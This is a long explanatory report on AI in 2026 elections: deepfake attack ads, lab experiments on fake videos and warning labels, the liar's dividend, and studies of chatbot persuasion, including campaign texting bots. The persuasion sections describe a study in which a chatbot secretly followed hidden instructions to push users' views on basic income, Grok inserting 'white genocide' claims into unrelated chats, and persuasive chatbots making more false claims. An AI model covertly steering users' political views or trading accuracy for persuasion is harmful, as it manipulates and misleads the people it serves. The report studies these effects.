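| Republican primary, Kentucky's 4th district, May 2026 | An ad against Thomas Massie | Massie lost |
| Republican Senate runoff, Texas, May 2026 | Paxton's video of Cornyn | Paxton won |
| Senate election, Texas, November 2026 | Ads by Paxton and his allies about Talarico | Paxton lost |

In two of the four races, the side with the AI video won. Paxton won in May and lost in November, but neither result proves whether AI ads work, because other factors could explain each one. In Kentucky, for example, an ad gave Massie, a Republican congressman, an invented romance with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, after an opening notice that it was satirical and made with AI. Massie lost, but his opponent also had Trump's endorsement, and advertisers spent $33 million on the primary.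 The ad may have contributed to his defeat or made no difference.

National politics complicates any attempt to measure the effect of AI ads by comparing more races. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and in August Erika Franklin Fowler, the Wesleyan project's third director, described a public worried about the cost of living and a president with low approval. These conditions were bad for Republicans whatever kind of ads they ran. Republicans also paid for about nine tenths of the AI advertising, so comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else is close to comparing Republicans with Democrats.

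A researcher could avoid that problem by comparing Republicans only with other Republicans, but campaigns do not choose at random where to use AI. A candidate who is behind may be more willing to risk an offensive ad, and one who is short of money has more reason to want a cheap one. Suppose a party uses AI ads in ten races that it would otherwise lose by 3 percentage points, and none in ten races that it will win by 3. If the ads improve its margin by 1 point, it loses the first ten by 2 points and wins the others by 3. The AI races look 5 points worse, although the ads helped in every one. If parties instead used AI ads mainly in safe seats, useless ads would look effective.

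To measure the persuasion effect, researchers need comparable people who did not see the ad. In a close Senate race there are hardly any, because the ads run on television across the state and the most outrageous ones also spread on social media and in news reports. An advertiser could create such a group by showing an ad on streaming services only to randomly chosen households, but that would only measure the effect of the ad as a whole. To find out whether AI made it more persuasive, a third group would have to see the same accusations in an ad made without AI, because attack ads could distort an opponent's record long before AI video existed.

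Some of the possible damage would not appear in election results. Ridout fears that voters will decide not to believe anything, which would make it hard to vote on the basis of facts. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI was making this worse. Trust had been falling for years before campaigns could make these videos, so a further drop after 2026 would not by itself show that the videos caused it.

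## Do faked videos change minds, and does it help to label them?

Unlike the midterms, experiments have a comparable group of people who did not see the fake. Researchers randomly assign people to watch it or something else, so they know what caused any difference between the groups. But the conditions are less realistic. Participants usually watch a single video because someone has asked or paid them to, and most answer questions about it minutes later.

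### Can people still recognise AI video?

Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, showed 632 Americans a short video for or against a fictional ballot measure on housing assistance. Some participants saw a real video, and others saw an AI-generated counterpart that students at Utah Valley University made with publicly available tools. The researchers asked only afterwards whether the video was genuine. Of the people who saw a deepfake, 16.4% recognised it as fake and 58.7% thought it was real.

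Most participants assumed that the videos were real, and their answers did not help distinguish real videos from deepfakes. Across both kinds, 56.5% of answers were "real" and 19.3% were "deepfake". If half of the participants saw each kind, about 22% of those who watched a real video called it a deepfake, compared with 16.4% of those who watched a deepfake. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who knew nothing about them. Among people who watched a deepfake and were very sure of their answer, more than three times as many were wrong as right.

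Voters who know a politician can also judge whether the words sound like something that politician would say. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a social media post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The post had either a genuine video, the same video with a false caption, a cheapfake (edited without AI) or a deepfake. All the manipulated versions carried the false message that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. On a 7-point credibility scale, viewers gave the genuine post 3.78 and the deepfake 2.37, the lowest score. The experiment ran in spring 2023, and today's tools would leave fewer technical flaws for viewers to notice, but a surprising claim would still stand out.

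### Does a fake do more damage than the same claim in words?

The Austrians put little trust in the deepfake, but they thought less of von der Leyen after watching it. They rated her integrity 3.54 out of 7, compared with 4.06 among people who saw the genuine video. The rating among people who saw the cheapfake, 3.75, was not statistically distinguishable from either. Both fakes increased belief in the false claim by similar amounts, while the miscaptioned video had no reliable effect on that belief or on integrity ratings.

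Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran a larger test with 2,085 people, using invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for that person, but the same accusations in text did not. It made no difference whether AI or ordinary editing had produced the video.

Other experiments found less of an advantage for video. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes on 443 people. The videos planted memories of scandals that never happened, and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they did not consistently do better than plain text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, gave 982 Americans false stories about the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the disappearance of flight MH370, comparing text with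 AI-generated still images and with real videos put in a false context. The videos were more credible than text on Ukraine but not on MH370, and the AI images rarely did better than either text or video.

The studies may disagree partly because they covered different subjects. A video of a politician admitting to a bribe is evidence against that politician, whereas a picture of a missing aeroplane proves little about what happened to it. But the homemade deepfakes also showed political scandals, so the subject cannot be the whole explanation. The study that used them had about a fifth as many participants as Dan's, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference between video and text.

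Neither Dan nor Weikmann and colleagues could show that a deepfake does more harm than a fake made with ordinary editing. The advantage of AI is that it can make the target say anything, without the suitable footage an editor would need to distort.

Amacher and colleagues concluded that their deepfakes influenced opinion as effectively as real media, but their method was too weak to support this. Before and after showing people a video, they asked how they would vote, and counted the size of any change but not its direction. A one-step move towards the measure and a one-step move away each scored 1. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so even a video with no effect would have seemed to change opinions. The researchers could not subtract this noise because they had no group that watched no video. Their results are therefore consistent with real and fake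 videos both having no effect.

There is less evidence on how long the damage lasts. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands that surveyed people in three waves, and concludes that such videos can damage their targets.

### What a warning changes

A label protects viewers only if they notice it, believe it and then discount what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people discount a video after being told it is fake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a deepfake with another actor's face. A control group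 saw the real performance with slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say.

| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfake videos exist" (general) | 0.73 | 1.49 |
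| "This video is a deepfake" (specific) | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Control group, no audible confession | not tested | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real performance and raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning reduced that increase to 0.91 points, a drop of a little over 60%. Even participants who believed the warning still relied on what they had seen. The general warning worked almost as well against the deepfake, but it also made people doubt the real video.

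The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so these percentages are rough. The official was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out that some participants treated the fake video as a clue within a story. A voter who already dislikes a real politician might discount a fake even less, or might already think so little of the politician that one more video changes nothing. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that watching a public figure do something bad may leave negative emotions even in people who know the scene is synthetic.

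Labels have even less effect when the content is an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read messages on four policy questions, including drug imports and pay for college athletes, with different labels about who had written them. Labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Readers have less reason to discount a labelled argument than a labelled deepfake, because the merits of an argument for importing cheaper drugs don't depend on who wrote it, while a filmed confession is worthless if the person never made it.

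Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, put an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy and showed it to a representative sample of 3,861 people. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. Measuring only whether people trust a labelled message therefore does not show that the label protects them from it.

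### How labels fail outside the laboratory

Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video began. Campaigns have little reason to make a label so prominent. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the Republican Senate committee's fake video of Talarico was labeled "AI-generated" in easy-to-miss type in a corner. The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation tested small and large disclaimers on a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that many viewers did not notice the small disclaimer, while the larger one reduced viewers' trust.

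The foundation also put its disclaimer on a version of the ad that contained no AI material, and it made viewers more sceptical of that version too. The foundation represents consultants who would rather not have to label their ads, which is a reason for some caution, but the result fits what Clark and Lewandowsky found when they called a real video fake.

The wording of a label also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research that found people take "AI-generated" as describing how an image was made, but read "deepfake" or "manipulated" as an accusation that someone meant to mislead them. The foundation's disclaimer, which it modelled on state laws, was "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Viewers cannot tell from this whether the ad was manipulated or generated, or which part of it was affected. In the Senate committee's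 video, the fake Talarico recited social media posts that the real Talarico had written years before. A viewer who discounted everything in the video because of the label would have been wrong about the posts.

Viewers may also learn to assume that a video without a label is real. *That's another doom* points out that an earlier trial could not test this because it showed people only misleading AI images. Researchers also need to show false posts with ordinary photographs, to see whether people become more trusting of those. The risk is greatest when labeling is inconsistent, and in October nearly three quarters of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had no label. But most of Amacher's participants took videos to be real anyway, so missing labels may only reinforce an existing assumption.

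Corrections that explain what is false have worked better. In Dan's experiment, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage from a fake video and sometimes removed it. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks reduced the credibility of false text, images and video about equally. The researchers who made the homemade deepfakes told participants the truth, tested 300 people afterwards and detected no lasting effect on beliefs or memories. In all these studies, the people who saw the fake also saw the correction, which a campaign or newspaper can seldom arrange.

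### Do AI ads hurt the candidate who runs them?

Just before the 2024 election, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. Viewers found candidates who ran labelled ads less trustworthy and less appealing. When the ad was an attack, they rated the candidate it attacked above the one who ran it, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the center, told Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the largest effects were on ads aimed at the candidate's own party. People who already disliked an ad had little room to rate it lower. Ads aimed at a candidate's own party are meant to raise money and get supporters to vote.

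Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found that parties did not become less popular when people learned of their deceptive uses of AI. They told some of 4,451 Americans about such uses by Democratic or Republican candidates and told a control group nothing. Supporters of the accused party thought it had broken the rules but liked it as much as before, and independents did not change their ratings either. In a related experiment, reading about deceptive campaigns raised support for an immediate halt to AI development from 29% to 38%, so people seemed to blame the technology more than the politicians.

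Both results can be true, because a disclaimer may be one of the few things a viewer knows about an invented candidate, whereas people have long known the Democrats and Republicans. Jungherr and colleagues asked about parties, so they could have missed a penalty that fell on a single candidate. They also described the deception in a few lines of text, and a grotesque video might have annoyed people more.

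No experiment has shown that the penalty will last until 2028, and there are several reasons to expect it to shrink. In the consultants' test, viewers who were more familiar with technology lost less trust when they saw the disclaimer. Wang and colleagues found that perceived accuracy fell less when the use of AI was more prominent. The penalty also helps an opponent only if that opponent avoids AI ads. Paxton showed an AI-generated Cornyn dancing with Crockett, and Cornyn answered with an AI-generated Paxton in a convertible beside women captioned as his mistresses. Republican primary voters who disliked AI ads had no obvious way to punish one candidate without helping the other.

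Voters' dislike of AI could sustain the penalty for using it. In a May 2026 poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 35% of registered voters called AI mostly bad and 16% mostly good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios that Paxton might have done better to quote Talarico's own words than to risk becoming part of the backlash. FiftyPlusOne's author suspects that campaigns make such videos less to persuade voters than to get them shared by influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in followers and donations. If so, a campaign may accept a loss of trust among everyone else. Voters will most likely stop minding AI for ordinary production work but keep disliking fakes of opponents, without changing their votes over them.

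### When politicians call real evidence fake

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. They used real embarrassing remarks by four politicians who were no longer in office. Participants read about a remark, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and claimed either that nobody can know what is true any more or that opponents were behind it.

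Politicians could limit the loss of support by falsely calling written reports misinformation. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers were unwilling to support a politician who said nothing, but only 32–34% were unwilling after the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. The tactic mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. The researchers suggested that people find video harder to disbelieve.

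The advantage may have little to do with AI. In another of the experiments, a politician who called a story misinformation did better than one who apologised, but not measurably better than one who flatly denied it. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. A fact-check also eliminated the advantage.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a politician benefited from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. They showed 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read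 the apology.

An apology confirms the drunkenness, though, so some of that gap is a punishment for confessing. In the researchers' analysis, participants' greater suspicion that the clip was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points. The study had no group that heard nothing from the politician, so we can't tell how much the lie itself helped. Participants were also unfamiliar with the clips, as voters would be with damaging footage of an obscure candidate but not with a presidential nominee's gaffe.

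Real politicians now casually dismiss genuine videos as fake. In September 2025, Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House was probably AI-generated, although his own press office had already indicated that it was genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Supporters can also start the doubt. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded defeat was a deepfake.

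Persily, the Stanford law professor, told Axios that the main harm of AI media is that bad actors can dismiss something real, more than that people fall for fakes. Kreps added that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The experiments give this some support. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning, the kind of advice that schools and election officials give, lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. If the estimate from Amacher's figures is right, about one person in five already mistakes a genuine video for a deepfake.

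In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, an unlabelled deepfake raised belief in guilt by 2.43 points, while falsely labelling the real video lowered it by 0.89. When they tested the false label again with a different video and 223 people in Britain, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. By this rough comparison, a convincing fake probably does more damage per viewer than a false denial. Persily could still be right about the total harm, because a politician can deny any recording for free, and embarrassing real recordings far outnumber convincing fakes.

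The experiments offer little support for the related fear that false denials will also erode trust in the news media. Hearing a politician call a true story fake did not lower trust in the media compared with hearing no response, and Grohmann and colleagues found no difference in trust between the lie and the apology. But trust was already low, and the experiments tested the effect of one lie, not years of them. A better test would show the same genuine recordings to new samples of voters every year and record how many people believe them.

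## Can a conversation with an AI change a vote outside the laboratory?

An advertisement makes the same case to everyone who sees it, whether its pictures are real or fake. It cannot answer a viewer who worries that a candidate's tax plan would ruin her shop. A chatbot can ask about the shop, answer that worry and go on to the next one for as long as she is willing to talk. Canvassers also do this, but each can talk to only one household at a time, while a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once.

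Answering objections may not be the main reason such conversations persuade, because people seem to raise fewer objections with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who disagreed. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. Voters may well argue harder about a president than these participants did about exercise.

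*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial political issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Later that year, a very large British study found that conversation was more persuasive.

### Two studies from December 2025

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) revived the warnings about AI and elections. In late August and early September 2024, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants knew it would try to persuade them. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. 404 Media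 reported that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump.

The conversations seldom changed voting plans, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 towards Harris on such a scale still strongly prefers Trump.

The effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, with shifts of up to 10 points in many cases. Rand's explanation is that Americans already knew both candidates well and had heard most of the arguments, whereas Canadian campaigns start only shortly before the vote. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

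*Science* published the British study on the same day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Opinions moved 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

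Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, a gain of about three points in each case, so the message alone moved people about seven points. Most of the effect therefore came from reading an argument closely, and the rest from the exchange. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

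### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by giving each one of several strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. Giving the chatbot details about the participant, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added less than half a point on average, which is at odds with the common fear that AI will succeed by tailoring its messages to each voter.

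Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

People who don't own a large model can also build persuasive AI. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

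The most persuasive settings were also among the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

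Falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand told 404 Media that a chatbot pushed to make more and more factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbots could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but they were far less effective at promoting it when instructed to say only accurate things. Keeping a chatbot accurate therefore takes little persuasiveness from a campaign with a reasonable case but a great deal from one that wants to spread a baseless rumour.

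### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots can also get people to act, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total, they counted people as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political conversation.

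Chatbots that used facts about the issue changed opinions most but were the least effective at winning signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

Campaigns spend much of their effort on getting existing supporters to vote. An experiment that only asks which candidate people prefer would miss any effect a chatbot had on whether those supporters vote. But a chatbot that gets people to sign a petition may not get them to vote, because signing takes a minute and the chance comes straight after the conversation, while voting takes longer and the chance may come weeks later.

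### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them choose the issues and do about eight hours of paid research. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 87 members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

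| Who was persuading | Average shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The share of false claims a partner made had almost no relationship with whether participants thought that partner had lied.

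The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But all of these contests took place in typed text, and canvassers normally work face to face.

In September 2026 the team went back to 2,782 of the people whose opinions they had measured, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only told researchers what they wanted to hear would not still hold the new opinion months later. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change of opinion, but it does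 not establish how much of the other 11 points was real change that faded and how much was politeness.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less conspicuous version of this, in which a company would secretly tell its chatbot to argue for a political position whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.

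The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The main experiment included 3,160 of them. This group was more Democratic than the three states' registered voters as a whole (51.5% compared with 39.3%) and more likely to have voted in 2024 (83% compared with 72%).

Participants used a chatbot service that the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could transfer their preferences from it. Everyone spent the first four weeks getting used to the service through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026, and paid them $4 for each week that they held at least ten conversations.

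In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group did too, but at the end of the eight weeks they also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

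Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few politicians talk about it, it has supporters in both parties, and it can come up in many everyday conversations.

Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. Some of the mentions did not clearly argue the side the chatbot was supposed to take, and by the researchers' classification, more than half of the group never received such an argument. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks.

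The final survey asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have a guaranteed income to live on. The 2,566 people who completed these questions answered on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

The stealth chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction it argued, or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. That is equivalent to one person in twenty moving by one point. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, an average of about half a point. If the $1,500 question had been a ballot measure, the stealth chatbot would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

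The experiment could not have reliably detected an effect much smaller than the one it found. Based on its margin of error, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.045 standard deviations. The estimated effect was slightly smaller than that, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. For the imaginary ballot measure, the same threshold is about 3.4 percentage points, and the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The results therefore rule out an effect close to that of an open conversation, but not a shift of two or three points in the vote. Velez and colleagues say that effects of the size they found could matter in a close election.

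### Why was the effect so much smaller?

Many critics of the laboratory experiments point out that participants were paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues had already doubted, in the British study, that people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

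Velez and colleagues' data can be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from people never hearing the argument. Being in the stealth group raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on people who heard it. They also analyzed separately the people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, when any effect would be fresh.

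| Who is included | Effect in standard deviations | Share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 | 9% |
| Those who heard the argument | 0.068 | 19% |
| Those who heard it, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 39% |
| Open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |

Lack of exposure halved the effect, and the passage of time probably halved it again. The estimate for time is less certain, because people who happened to discuss money or work just before the survey may differ from the rest. An open argument still had about two and a half times the effect of a fresh hidden one. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained discussion. Sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

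The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to make an argument. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even the group with the most openings heard only about two arguments in eight weeks, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot that brings up politics every day.

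The researchers had evidence that the chatbot could persuade people. Before the launch, they tested both models on 1,000 other people in open conversations about basic income, and both had large effects. They had also tested hidden instructions on a different subject. For about a week in July, whenever social media came up, the chatbot told some participants about its benefits and gave others a balanced account. This time the researchers paid people to bring the subject up, and the one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment.

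That test weakens the reassuring reading of the paper's title, because hidden persuasion worked fairly well once the user had raised the subject. The main obstacle was that people rarely did. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the service concerned the midterms, even during the campaign. This obstacle does not apply to voters who ask a chatbot for advice about an election.

People outside a laboratory can also choose whom they talk to. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. People in Velez and colleagues' stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend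 it or keep using it.

But suspicion cannot explain why the stealth effect was so small. People rated the open conversation as far more biased than the stealth one, yet it moved them ten times as much. The effect was larger among people who had trusted the service beforehand, but that difference could easily have been chance. Bias probably hurts a company more by driving users away than by making its arguments less persuasive, but this experiment could not properly measure the loss of users because it paid participants to stay.

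Competing messages can't explain the small effect here, because basic income was hardly an issue in the 2026 campaign and the stealth chatbot had little to compete with. They are a reason to expect an even smaller effect in a presidential race, as Velez and colleagues do, since voters there also hear from the other side. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory, and Rand's comparison of the United States with Canada and Poland suggests that people who have already heard many arguments are harder to persuade.

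All the follow-ups show that the effects fade. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Repeated conversations could in principle make up for this. The weekly surveys of the stealth group showed no sign of a growing effect, but each person received too few arguments for much of an effect to build up. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small. As a result, there is no measure of how much of the 21-point shift from the open conversation would have lasted until election day.

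### Campaign chatbots that answer texts

Campaigns began to use conversational AI on a noticeable scale in 2026, mostly by text message. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. The AI tries to persuade openly, whereas Velez and colleagues' experiment used hidden instructions. Open persuasion works well in the laboratory, but its effect here depends heavily on how many people reply.

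The best-documented case is the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts offered a "virtual assistant" to answer questions about Taylor's record. By the group's own count, reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, about 1%, responded.

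Taylor won easily, but as with the AI ads, the result alone does not show whether the chatbot helped. The replies are also hard to interpret, because people who answer a political text are probably more interested in the election than those who ignore it, and some will have written only to complain or ask where to vote.

Other industry figures also come from companies with something to sell. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to texts. He also said his firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both could be true if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. He said that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would produce between 12,500 and 50,000 such exchanges. In that case, about one recipient in a hundred has a discussion as long as those that moved people in the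 experiments.

Nobody knows how many campaigns use these tools, partly because the vendors' clients prefer not to say. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told NPR that it had worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By the summer it had reached about half that number. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found a growing number of campaigns experimenting with the technology in late October. One candidate, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted them to feel that someone was listening.

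AI persuasion may move to phone calls. The Russian online newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), described an experiment in which an AI called about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Unlike the 2024 robocall that imitated Biden, which played a recording, this AI could argue with the person it called. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the effect varied by topic and listener.

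Others in the business doubt that this will work well. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly handles texts written by humans, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. He thinks campaigns should at least immediately disclose that the sender is a bot, though he admits that a disclaimer defeats much of the purpose. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that overuse had already ruined political texting and that AI was not the way to "rescue channels that people already hate".

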